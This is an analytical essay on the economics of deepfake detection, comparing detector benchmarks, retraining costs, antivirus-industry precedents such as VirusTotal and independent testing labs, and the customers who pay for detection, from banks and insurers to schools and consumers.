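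High scores on standard tests are also weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to fakes. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to detect fakes and added the simplest possible classifier. They trained only the classifier, using genuine videos and the output of a single generator. Across the 31 generators in a large video test, the resulting detector had an average AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best specialised detector. But its results for individual generators ranged from 63% to 100%, so a buyer who saw only the average would not know that it was of little use against some generators.

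### What regular retraining achieves

BitMind's detector comes from a system designed to keep training data fresh. In an open competition, some participants run the newest generators and earn more if their output fools the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one earns a reward. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. From time to time, BitMind takes the winning detector, trains it further and releases it as a product.

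In July 2026 Miyachi and Uys compared three versions of a detection product on the same test, using fakes from generators that the oldest version had never seen. For images, the AUROC rose from 84.2% for the November 2025 version to 89.1% for January 2026 and 90.2% for April. For video, it rose from 86.4% to 90.4% and then 93.6%. The later versions had trained on other output from these generators, so the test measures how much retraining improves detection once samples are available, not how well the product detects fakes from a generator that is new to it.

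The oldest version's results are the better guide to that. They are well above the 44% to 70% in DF26, and its video test, like DF26, included Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. The two tests used different videos, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a detector with recent and varied training data gets worse gradually. A detector trained only on face swaps from 2019 may fail completely.

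Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes that participants made between late June and 8 July, more than two months later. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little change from week to week. The test included no genuine items, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would have raised at the same setting.

BitMind's detector is weakest on false alarms. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 it had an AUROC of 82%, the same as the best retrained public detector and slightly above the 79% of the best commercial one that Chandra and colleagues tested. But with a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 24% of the fakes. If a platform scanned a million videos and 10,000 were fake, it would find 2,400 of the fakes and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be correct. BitMind tested its own product and had reason to present it well,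 so this poor result is more credible than the good ones.

Deepfake detectors get worse without updates, just as antivirus programs without current signatures missed newer viruses. The antivirus industry still made money for decades.

### What upkeep has to pay for

A first version of a detector is now fairly cheap. Academic groups publish theirs for free, and Pagon and colleagues came close to the best of them with a general-purpose model and a simple classifier. But no free detector recognises this month's generators, and most of the money has to go into one that does.

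Much of the cost is in the data. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours on Nvidia H200 processors to make 1,626 videos with the three open generators, or about 16 minutes per five-second video. They paid for access to the four commercial generators through Higgsfield, a platform whose terms allow them to use the videos to test a detector but not to train one. A defender who respects such terms may need a separate agreement with each generator's maker, while a criminal can use the service without one.

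Fakes made in a laboratory differ from those in circulation, so someone also has to keep collecting and labelling examples from circulation. Chandra and colleagues found this so costly that their collection was large enough for testing but not for training on a wide scale. Genuine material needs refreshing too, because new phones and editing programs change how ordinary pictures look, and a detector that was not trained on a new camera's output may flag it as fake. After each retraining, the developer has to check whether the detector has become worse at something it used to do well, as happened with the LTX videos.

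BitMind's competition spreads this work among many participants, but somebody still has to fund their rewards. These costs continue after the detector is finished. If a grant pays for two years of research but no retraining, the resulting detector may be useful for some months after the grant runs out. The three BitMind versions suggest that a five-month-old detector can already be 6 or 7 percentage points behind.

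Retraining recovers accuracy only while detectable differences remain between real and synthetic media. If the total variation distance (TV) between them keeps shrinking, each round of retraining will cost as much as the last but recover less accuracy. A funder would then see the true positive rate on new generators fall, even when measured right after retraining. The 2026 results don't appear to show this yet for video as a whole. For single clips that come from an unknown source and contain no request for money, it is the outcome a funder has most reason to watch for.

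## Shared samples and independent tests

Much of the cost of maintaining a detector comes from finding new samples. Antivirus vendors reduced this cost by exchanging malware samples with competitors, and outside laboratories tested products and told customers which ones worked. Developers of deepfake detectors have only begun to set up similar sharing and testing.

### The malware pool

Copying a malware sample costs almost nothing. If ten vendors each find a different tenth of the new malware and exchange everything, each gets ten times as many samples for the same work. But a vendor can free ride by taking the other nine-tenths without sharing its own.

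VirusTotal, a website founded in 2004, organised the exchange on a large scale. Anyone can upload a suspicious file and see the verdicts of several dozen antivirus programs, and the programs' vendors receive new samples in return. Google later bought the site. By 2016 it received about 1.2 million files a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. The public could scan files for free, while companies paid for access to the files and verdicts.

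Companies that paid for access to the database didn't have to contribute to it. Some young security companies, including a few valued at $1 billion or more, received the older vendors' verdicts without supplying any of their own. According to SBS's *Software security suffering*, executives told Reuters that some relied on the database completely and kept their own analysis private for fear that others would notice. The older vendors, which had the most customers and supplied most of the samples, pressed for a change.

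VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced in May 2016 that any scanning company receiving antivirus results through VirusTotal's automated interface must add its own scanner to the public site. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. Cylance, one of the younger companies, gave up its access rather than share its technology. CrowdStrike negotiated and by August had connected part of its detection system to the site (Menn, 2016, *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*). At least four of the newer vendors joined AMTSO, according to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*.

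The rule worked because VirusTotal could cut off anyone who ignored it, and most companies needed the pool more than secrecy. The blocklist operator MAPS discouraged volunteers who supplied its data when it began charging, whereas VirusTotal demanded more of the data that made its pool valuable.

Some companies had a better reason for holding back. Cylance's chief executive, Stuart McClure, told The Christian Science Monitor that competitors "would steal all of our convictions", meaning its verdicts on files. Copying also spreads one vendor's false positives to other vendors' products. At least one victim of copying had retaliated with sabotage, according to a Reuters story that CyberCureMe also ran as *Hacking fears as Google chops ‘freeloading’ security firms*.

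VirusTotal forbids vendors from copying verdicts without checking them. It also forbids anyone from using its results to compare products, because some programs have features that may not work on the site. Buyers who want to know which product is best therefore need a separate test.

### Who pays for product tests

Virus Bulletin in Britain, AV-Test in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria test antivirus programs and publish the results. Buyers have little reason to pay for results they can read for free, so much of the testers' funding comes from the vendors.

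According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, vendors enter its public tests for free but may pay for feedback afterwards and for the right to use its logo in advertising. The laboratory also receives subsidies from public bodies, including the European Union and the Tyrol regional government. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* states that all major testers charge for such services and that the fees do not influence results. Even so, a laboratory can license its logo to more vendors when more products do well, so a harsh test may reduce its income.

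NSS Labs, an American tester, got more of its money from buyers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it sold research subscriptions to companies and charged vendors nothing for its group tests, though it sold them marketing rights after publishing the results. In 2017 it published poor results for CrowdStrike's main product, which led to several lawsuits. In 2018 it sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, accusing them of organising a boycott. It objected in particular to a draft AMTSO standard that required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019) notes that vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO.

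NSS Labs lost most of this dispute. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in May 2019, admitted that the 2017 results were incomplete, retracted them and apologised. In August a judge dismissed its antitrust claims, partly because it had not shown how the alleged boycott harmed the market, and it later dropped the suit. CrowdStrike evidently had a grievance, but a laboratory that publishes unfavourable results also needs money for lawyers. In its 2019 test, NSS Labs withheld the names of the products with low scores, which buyers would most want to know.

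Vendors can also cheat. In 2015 the three European laboratories withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360. They found that Qihoo had submitted a version using its rival Bitdefender's engine, while customers got a version with that engine off by default, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). Qihoo denied supplying a different version and left the tests, as South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported.

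### A market for lemons

Tests matter because buyers who can't recognise quality won't pay for it. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. Suppose half the detectors on sale are good and half are poor. A good one is worth $100 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $70 to maintain. A poor one is worth $20 and costs $10.

1. If buyers could tell them apart, good detectors would sell for between $70 and $100, and both sides would gain.
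2. Buyers can't tell, so they will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20 = $60.
3. At $60, the vendor of a good detector loses $10 per customer. It leaves the market or stops paying for upkeep.
4. Buyers learn that only poor detectors are left, and will now pay at most $20.

With these numbers, good detectors survive only if they make up at least 62.5% of the market, the share at which the average value reaches $70. A reliable test, a money-back guarantee or a trusted brand can prevent the collapse.

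Fake antivirus programs show how badly some buyers judged quality. A web page would show a fake scan of a visitor's computer and report infections that did not exist. Once installed, the program displayed warnings until the owner bought a licence. For *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software*, Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues (2011) obtained copies of the servers that ran three such businesses, including their sales records.

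| Business | Period covered | Installations | Licences sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | About 3 months in 2010 | 8.4 million | 189,342 | $11.3 million |
| AV2 | 16 months, 2009–2010 | 6.6 million | 137,219 | $5.0 million |
| AV3 | March 2008 to August 2010 | 91.3 million | 1,969,953 | $116.9 million |

The three took about $133 million in total. A fourth seller, Innovative Marketing, logged 4.5 million orders in 11 months of 2008, which MIT Technology Review valued at nearly $180 million a year. Licences from the three businesses cost about $50 to $100, well above the $29.99 that Symantec charged for a Norton renewal in 2005. Fewer than 10% of buyers asked for a refund. The licence key turned off the warnings, so the program seemed to have worked, since a genuine antivirus program that has stopped every virus also shows no warnings.

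These sales support only part of the lemons argument. They show that many people could not tell a real product from a fake one, but these buyers were frightened and overpaid, whereas Akerlof's buyers are cautious and pay too little. The fakes also did not drive out genuine vendors, whose well-known brands and test results helped them keep charging for their products.

Deepfake detectors are at least as hard to judge. The owner of an infected PC often finds out eventually, but a newsroom that publishes a fake its detector missed may never learn of the mistake. Most vendors are also too new to have a long record.

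### Two tests of deepfake detectors

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. It used deliberately difficult fakes, such as real photographs in which AI had changed one small area. The median AUROC was 90% for the five commercial services, 63% for the seven general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, and 57% for the 24 detectors that were free to download.

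Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a rule that calls every image fake would be right 79% of the time. Only three of the 36 detectors beat that figure, and one of the three had flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of fakes flagged, FN the number of fakes missed, FP the number of genuine images flagged, and TN the number of genuine images passed. A perfect detector scores 1. The "always fake" rule never passes an image, so TN and FN are both zero, and by convention its score is 0. The table gives the results for the commercial services at their default settings.

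| Service | AUROC | MCC | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98% | 0.88 | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.2 seconds |
| Reality Defender | 89% | 0.65 | 84% | 2 of 21 | 21.9 seconds |
| TruthScan | 92% | 0.32 | 35% | 0 of 21 | 5.3 seconds |
| Hive | 90% | 0.29 | 30% | 0 of 21 | 1.7 seconds |
| Sightengine | 70% | 0.26 | 25% | 0 of 21 | 1.1 seconds |

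TruthScan and Hive ranked fakes above genuine images about as well as Reality Defender did, but they missed most of the fakes because their default thresholds were too high for these images. A customer with enough labelled examples could find a better threshold, but most customers have none, which is partly why they want to buy a detector.

With only 21 genuine images, the test is too small to show much about false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine images, far too many for a large platform, would still have an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of flagging none of them. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran each detector only once. Because 78 of the images were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, results might differ for larger ones.

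In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media since 2018. In September 2025 they ran nine commercial tools on 232 images and three on 173 videos.

| Tool | Accuracy, images | AUROC, images | Accuracy, videos | AUROC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 94% | 96% | – | – |
| Incode | 91% | 53% | 77% | 45% |
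| Is It AI | 90% | 96% | – | – |
| AI or Not | 89% | 95% | 75% | 59% |
| Hive Moderation | 84% | 94% | 45% | 78% |
| Winston | 62% | 86% | – | – |
| BrandWell | 59% | 39% | – | – |
| Deepfake Detector | 50% | 69% | – | – |
| Illuminarty | 49% | 70% | – | – |
| "Always fake" rule | 86% | 50% | 82% | 50% |

Four tools beat the "always fake" rule on images, but none did on videos. Incode's accuracy was 91%, but its AUROC was close to that of random guessing. It also rejected some items, mainly because it looks for faces. Lin and colleagues note that several companies advertise accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the tested tools were below 65%.

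This test also has only about 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, and most of the material concerns American politics. The labelling instructions counted memes, cartoons and simple edits as fake even if they were made without AI, so a tool could lose marks for correctly reporting that an item wasn't AI-generated.

Both tests included Hive. Its AUROC on images was similar, 94% and 90%, but it caught about 81% of the fakes in the first test and 30% in the second. A buyer who had read only one of the studies could have badly misjudged how many fakes Hive would catch. Part of the difference may come from changes to the product in the ten months between the tests. Lin and colleagues could not afford the subscriptions they needed to keep testing, so their results, like the detectors, go out of date unless someone pays to update them.

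Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from Semantic Forensics, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. On images, the detectors had AUROCs of only 30% to 57%. The programme had ended, and the researchers suggest that the detectors may not have been updated since. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, continues the programme's mission. The government had paid for the detectors' first versions, which were still free to use, but they were of little help against recent political fakes.

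### What free detectors do to the price

Three graduate students at the Georgia Institute of Technology nearly matched the best commercial detector using free software. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) further trained standard image-recognition models on 60% of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of suspicious media from 2024. On the other 40%, their best detectors were 81% accurate, compared with 82% for the leading commercial one. A detector that always answered "fake" would have scored 61%.

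An earlier attempt with much the same method had reached only 63%. Castaneda and colleagues improved on this mainly by choosing better training settings, such as a lower learning rate, which makes the model change less at each step. The set of images was evidently large enough to learn from, although the earlier results had suggested otherwise.

The comparison favours the students, because they trained on images from the same collection as the test and took the commercial detector's 82% from the original study instead of retesting it. But the gap of one percentage point is only about eight of the 789 test images, so chance alone could explain it.

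A vendor therefore can't charge much for the model itself, but it can charge for recent labelled examples that keep the model useful, and for updating it. The free detectors in VendorBench-100 did poorly partly because most had not been trained on the newer generators. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to collect and label fresh fakes. A large bank could do this itself, so no vendor could charge it much more than that. A vendor with 50 customers could cover the same cost by charging each $10,000, which a smaller bank might be willing to pay.

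General-purpose AI models may push prices down further, since many companies already subscribe to one. In the test by Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUROC of 97% on images and 85% on videos, higher than any of the dedicated commercial tools. Such models can search the web, which may have helped because well-known political fakes have often been debunked there. On the more obscure images in VendorBench-100, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached only 79%. Companies that check private calls or documents can't count on finding an earlier debunking online, so they have more reason to pay for a specialised detector.

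### Sharing or secrecy

Buyers need tests, and defenders need shared samples and tools, but all of these can also help attackers. Leibowicz and colleagues list five degrees of exposure for a detector. Its developer can publish the trained model, let anyone submit items without limit, publish the design but not the trained model, restrict access to approved users, or keep even its existence secret. An attacker with access to a published model can train a generator until the detector no longer recognises its output, but outsiders can't check whether a secret detector works.

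Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a level of exposure between these extremes. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would vet journalists and others for access to a limited number of queries on weaker detectors, and would pass the most dangerous items up to the stronger ones. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that without enough money for vetting and training, people in poorer countries could be left with little access.

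Testing a secret detector is also awkward. If the tester sends images to the vendor's server, the vendor can keep them and train on them, so the next test needs new images. If the vendor hands over its software, it risks a leak, and the tester has to trust that customers get the same version, which they did not in the Qihoo case. Deshmukh and colleagues released their images so that others could repeat the test, but vendors can now train on them too.

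VirusTotal partly solves the problem of attackers testing malware against scanners, because anyone who uploads a new virus to the site also gives it to the antivirus companies. But some fake antivirus sellers paid other services to track detection rates, and changed their programs until few scanners caught them. A public deepfake checker could do the same as VirusTotal by keeping every upload and sharing it with developers. But people would upload private pictures and recordings of calls, which they might not want dozens of companies to have.

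The samples would also need labels. Lin and colleagues drew their test from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which researchers keep expanding and others can use. At least two people, mostly students, annotate each incident by hand. By October 2025 the database held 939 images and 502 videos, fewer items than VirusTotal received every two minutes in 2016. Antivirus programs could label most of VirusTotal's files automatically, but deepfake detectors are not yet reliable enough to label one another's training data.

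The law limits the sharing of sexual images much more. In many countries it is a crime to possess or pass on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, and researchers usually need a specific legal exemption to handle it. Laboratories that exchange sexual deepfakes of adults without the consent of the people shown may also be breaking the law, and they repeat the harm to those people. Organisations can share hashes, which are short codes computed from an image that let a platform recognise copies of it. Like a virus signature, a hash works only for known items, and developers can't use it to train a detector for new ones.

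Ordinary vendors therefore can't pool this material, and ordinary laboratories can't test how well detectors find it. That work falls to the police and the few child-protection bodies legally permitted to handle the images, and these bodies depend largely on public money and donations.

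## Who buys synthetic media detection today

Call centres provide the clearest evidence that customers will pay to detect synthetic media. Pindrop, an American company founded in 2011, sells software that checks callers' voices to banks, retailers and other companies. By April 2025 its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $100 million, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop surpasses $100M in annual recurring revenue, kicks off BU podcast*. In 2026 its chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, said that revenue was "well north of USD 100m" and that the company had been cash-flow positive since 2025, according to ION Analytics' *Pindrop could step up acquisitions in agentic security as its deepfake detection*.

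Those figures cover all of Pindrop's products, and its original business was confirming that callers are the customers they claim to be. In July 2024 John Chambers, an investor and board member, predicted that the new deepfake product would reach $5 million a year in record time, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop raises $100M in venture debt to scale voice deepfake protection*. That would be about 5% of the revenue Pindrop announced nine months later. The product has grown since, but Pindrop's success mostly shows that companies pay for fraud prevention, of which deepfake detection is one part.

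### Banks and call centres

Pindrop publishes list prices on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, but large customers can negotiate their own prices (*Pindrop Anti-Fraud and Authentication Platform*). Modulate, a voice-analysis company in Boston, advertises a much lower price for detection alone (Modulate, 2026).

| Product | List price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pindrop fraud detection, up to a million calls | $250,000 a year | 25 cents per call |
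| The same with deepfake detection | $300,000 a year | 30 cents per call |
| Pindrop for video meetings, up to 100 users | $54,000 a year | $540 per user |
| Modulate voice detection | from $0.25 per hour of audio | about 2 cents per five-minute call |

A bank that already has Pindrop's fraud detection pays another 5 cents per call to detect deepfakes. That is also the price in the earlier example, where a bank with a million calls gained about $800,000 a year before upkeep. The vendor's price includes upkeep, so the bank would keep nearly all of that gain. It would still gain about $550,000 if it bought the whole $300,000 package only to catch cloned voices, provided its losses and the detector's accuracy matched those in the example.

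Most banks have reasons beyond deepfakes to buy the package. Balasubramaniyan told ION Analytics that AI bots account for 4% of attacks on financial companies, compared with 30% in retail and 70% in healthcare. If those figures are roughly right, a bank mainly needs protection from other kinds of fraud, and deepfake detection is a fairly cheap addition. Pindrop also sells BotStopper, a standalone product for telling human callers from machines, at a list price of $250,000 a year, five times the price of the add-on.

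Modulate says its detector costs less than a hundredth as much as competing products, but the gap in list prices appears smaller. A million five-minute calls contain about 83,000 hours of audio, which would cost about $21,000 at Modulate's starting price, a little under half the price of Pindrop's $50,000 add-on. The add-on is cheaper for calls longer than 12 minutes, although a buyer must already have Pindrop's main product. Still, competition is pushing prices down. Lower prices help banks, but a vendor that earns about 2 cents per call needs 240 million calls to cover $5 million of yearly costs.

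Banks will probably keep paying for detection as long as they have to cover the losses from fraudulent calls. They have less reason to stay with any one supplier. If a cheaper detector works as well, or calling customers back stops more fraud, a bank can switch when its contract ends.

### Identity checkers and employers

Some companies check identities for other companies. A customer opening an account online may have to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and a fraudster can submit a synthetic face instead. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the phone's camera and feeds a prepared video directly into the app. Biometric Update's *Deepfake Detection Market Report Buyers Guide* (2025) says that some businesses have found active financial accounts criminals opened with deepfakes.

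In July 2026 the identity verification company AU10TIX (2026) announced that it would add Reality Defender's deepfake detector to its own checks on selfies. AU10TIX has a lasting reason to pay for detection because its customers would leave if it kept approving synthetic people. The deal also makes Reality Defender one of several suppliers to AU10TIX's product, and few of the final customers will know its name.

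Employers have begun buying detection for video calls. In the best-known case, from 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Pindrop's meetings product costs $540 per user a year, about thirty times what MessageLabs earned per user from email filtering in 2008. For a company with 100 users in sensitive positions, the product would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $25 million loss by about 0.2 percentage points. However, few companies could lose that much in one call, and requiring a second person to confirm large payments costs very little.

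Recruitment may provide steadier demand, because employers interview strangers every week. Balasubramaniyan says that one in six job candidates is fake, and that one in 47 applicants for American jobs in early 2026 came from North Korea, up from one in 343 in 2025. His company, Pindrop, profits from such fears. Many of these applicants may also be real people using false names, and a deepfake detector would not flag them because their faces are genuine. That may be why GetReal Security (2026), the company Farid co-founded, now combines its detector with continuous identity checks during calls.

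In August 2026 Deel bought the Israeli detection company Clarity for $45 million to $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows*. Deel runs payroll and hiring software for more than 40,000 organisations. It already used Clarity's product internally, and will now build it into recruitment, the issuing of laptops and access to company systems. Deel can earn the money back from customers who choose its platform partly for security, much as Google used Postini's spam filter to sell office software.

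Clarity became known for authenticating footage of the Israel-Hamas war for the Israeli government and news publishers. It then moved to corporate identity checks, and its entire engineering team now works for a payroll company.

### Insurers

An insurer loses its own money when it accepts a faked photograph of a damaged car. Veridox, a startup in Manchester, checks the images and documents in claims for signs of editing before they reach an investigator. Its customers include the Canadian insurer Wawanesa, two law firms and some airlines, according to *Veridox raises $6.5M to detect AI-faked images in insurance claims* (Stanciuc, 2026). Veridox is building an "AI Courtroom" for difficult images, in which one AI agent argues that an image is real, another argues that it is fake, and a third decides.

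The British insurer Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 per claim. At that value, a £1 check could pay for itself by stopping one false claim in every 12,000 claims checked, not counting the cost of false alarms. But the £233 million covers suspect claims of every kind. Aviva said only that a growing number involved AI-generated images or edited documents, and it found these claims with its existing methods.

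Insurers can also check a claim by sending someone to look at the car or asking the garage for its invoice. A detector mainly helps them decide which claims to check this way, so they may keep paying for a fairly inaccurate one if it directs investigators better than chance. Veridox plans to spend its new funding on sales staff and a shared workspace for investigators, so it too expects to sell more than the detector.

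### Investors' money and customers' money

Veridox's $6.5 million came from investors, who are betting on future customers. The table separates money of this kind from evidence that customers pay.

| Company | Evidence that customers pay | Money from investors, lenders or a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Pindrop | Over $100 million a year for all products | Over $200 million in shares, and a $100 million loan in 2024 |
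| Reality Defender | Says it doubled its clients in a quarter | Undisclosed investments from BNY, Samsung and KPMG |
| GetReal | Sells to companies and government agencies | $17.5 million in 2025 |
| Modulate | Published prices | $25 million in 2026 |
| Clarity | Deel used the product before buying the company | $16 million in 2024, then a sale for about $40–50 million |
| Veridox | Named customers | $7.8 million in total |

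In *Defining the Standard for Deepfake Defense* (Levin), Reality Defender's sales chief also wrote that the company was on pace to triple its revenue, but gave no amount. That growth would mean something very different for the company's survival if revenue started at $1 million rather than $30 million.

Some investors in detection companies are also potential customers. The bank BNY invested in Reality Defender in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*. The American branch of the accounting firm KPMG bought a minority stake in September 2026 and will use the detector in its own fraud-prevention work, according to Umesh (2026), in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*. GetReal's investors include the venture arm of the bank Capital One and In-Q-Tel, which invests for American intelligence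 agencies, as GetReal's lawyers at O'Melveny (2025) announced. These investors know the problem at first hand, so their investments are better evidence of demand than an ordinary venture round. However, a small stake is also a cheap way for a bank to follow a technology that it may never buy on a large scale.

Market forecasts are weaker evidence. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a forecast of almost 5.5 billion voice checks a year by 2028. The whole industry would earn about $110 million a year from these checks at 2 cents each, and almost $1.4 billion at 25 cents. It is therefore hard to judge from the number of checks whether vendors can cover their costs.

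A report for the British government found that the number of detection providers worldwide had risen by nearly 380% since 2017. But 83% were small or very small, and most were still in early funding rounds and struggling to grow, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*. Larger companies have started buying them, as happened to spam-filter companies in the 2000s. The call-security company Hiya bought the voice-detection startup Loccus.ai in 2024, and the cybersecurity company Cheq bought Deduce, which detects AI-generated identities, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection platform Deduce acquired by Cheq* (January 2025). An acquisition can keep a detector funded, but the new owner may stop offering it to customers outside its own market.

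### Governments

Governments paid for much of the early research. DARPA began its Media Forensics programme (MediFor) in 2016. Its researchers looked for inconsistencies in an image's pixels, lighting and shadows, and content, such as weather that did not match the supposed date. The next programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), also tried to identify where a piece of media came from and whether its maker meant harm.

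DARPA funds research for a few years and expects others to turn it into products. Its SemaFor program trained researchers and produced methods that companies could build on. But it left no customer who needed its detectors to keep working, which may explain why the detectors did poorly in the 2025 test by Lin and colleagues.

The British government is funding tests of detectors. The Home Office has launched a testing framework with the tax authority, the Alan Turing Institute and others, described in a UK government case study. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the market study in late 2024, and its *Deepfake detection technology* (2026) still describes the market as "nascent". Public money suits testing because no single vendor has much reason to fund a test that its rivals might win. But the framework will need new fakes every year, and ministers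 can cut its budget without immediate complaints from voters.

Police forces, tax offices and intelligence agencies also need detectors for their own work. They handle evidence and identity documents every day, so they have more reason than a research agency to renew a contract. But selling to them is slow. In the British study, some American vendors said they felt shut out because they first had to join official supplier lists.

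### Platforms and the makers of generators

Social media companies could buy more detection than anyone else, since they handle the most material. According to the British study, they have taken a "wait and see" approach, partly because they are unsure how the Online Safety Act applies to synthetic media. Meta's 2020 detection contest was a one-time expense. Platforms now put some of their effort into matching uploads against known images and the faces of people who ask for protection, which is cheaper than checking whether every upload is synthetic.

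Video-meeting services have a stronger motive, but so far much of the spending comes from the companies that use them. Reality Defender, for example, sells employers applications that plug into Zoom and Microsoft Teams. If Microsoft built a good detector into Teams, as it built its Defender antivirus into Windows, vendors like Reality Defender would lose much of their current business.

The maker of a generator can produce unlimited labelled samples of its own output at little cost. OpenAI tried to use this advantage in January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, when it released a free classifier for AI-written text. In OpenAI's test, the classifier labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as likely AI-written. At those rates, if a tenth of the essays in a class were AI-written, only about one in four of the essays it flagged would have been AI-written. OpenAI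 withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

OpenAI did not replace its public text detector with another one. It said it would work on provenance instead, and developed a text watermark that it did not release. In 2024 it gave selected researchers a detector for images from its own generator, DALL-E 3. In OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, but it recognised only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, offers a free tool for detecting speech made with its own software.

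Companies that make generative models can afford to build detectors for their own output, and offering them helps their reputation with regulators and the press. But a company whose users include students has reason to fear that a reliable text detector would drive some of them to a competitor. A detector that covers only one company's output also won't catch a criminal who uses an open model.

### Schools

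Schools and universities have kept buying text detectors anyway, mostly from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many of them already used. Turnitin added AI detection in April 2023. CalMatters, a Californian news site, reported that the California State University campuses paid Turnitin more than $1.1 million in 2025, including about $163,000 extra for AI detection. As with Pindrop, the detector is a small addition to an existing contract, which makes it easy to renew.

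A university loses no money when a student hands in an AI-written essay, although its degrees may lose value if this becomes common. A false accusation mostly harms the student. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the advertised 1% false positive rate could have led to about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Universities can instead hold more exams in classrooms or ask students to explain their work in person. Those that keep the detector may value it as a deterrent or as proof that they are doing something about AI, and it can serve either purpose without being accurate.

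### Consumers and the antivirus companies

Antivirus companies are now trying to sell deepfake detection to the households that pay for their other products. In August 2024, McAfee launched its Deepfake Detector on some Lenovo laptops, with a free 30-day trial and a price of $9.99 for the first year. Symantec had similarly put trial copies of its software on new PCs in the 2000s. In 2025, McAfee made deepfake detection part of a broader scam detector, which it included in its main subscriptions at no extra charge. Gen also added deepfake detection to its Norton subscriptions.

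In 2024, Trend Micro also added warnings about deepfakes in live video calls to its existing security platform for corporate customers, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection firms buy build and buddy up to combat growing threat*.

Bitdefender, by contrast, launched RealCheck as a standalone product in June 2026 (Bitdefender, 2026). RealCheck estimates whether a video is manipulated and whether its purpose is malicious. The second estimate is useful to consumers, who don't need a warning about every dubbed clip or joke. If RealCheck is still a separate product in a few years, that will be evidence that households will pay for detection by itself. The decisions at McAfee and Gen suggest that they expect to gain more from using detection to keep existing subscribers than from selling it separately.

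Bundling detection with antivirus software probably makes consumer detection easier to fund, since a subscriber who never encounters a deepfake may still renew for the antivirus program. It also makes it hard for customers to tell whether the vendor is keeping the detector up to date.

### Free services for journalists

TrueMedia.org's free service ran suspicious media through several detectors, including its own software and tools from partner organisations. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, launched it in January 2024 because of that year's elections. According to Kim's *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, one donor, the Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, paid for its entire first year.

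The service analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in under a year, according to its closing statement, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). It shut down in mid-January 2025, two months after the American election. Etzioni told GeekWire (*TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*) that this "seemed to be a natural ending point" and that the high cost of maintaining the service had contributed to the decision. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but decided that this did not fit its charter.

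The election was a natural end for TrueMedia's donor-funded project, but newsrooms still had to check for fakes the following week. Spamhaus solved a similar funding problem by charging large email providers and serving small users for free. TrueMedia would also have needed large paying customers, but the obvious candidates, social media platforms, had little reason to pay.

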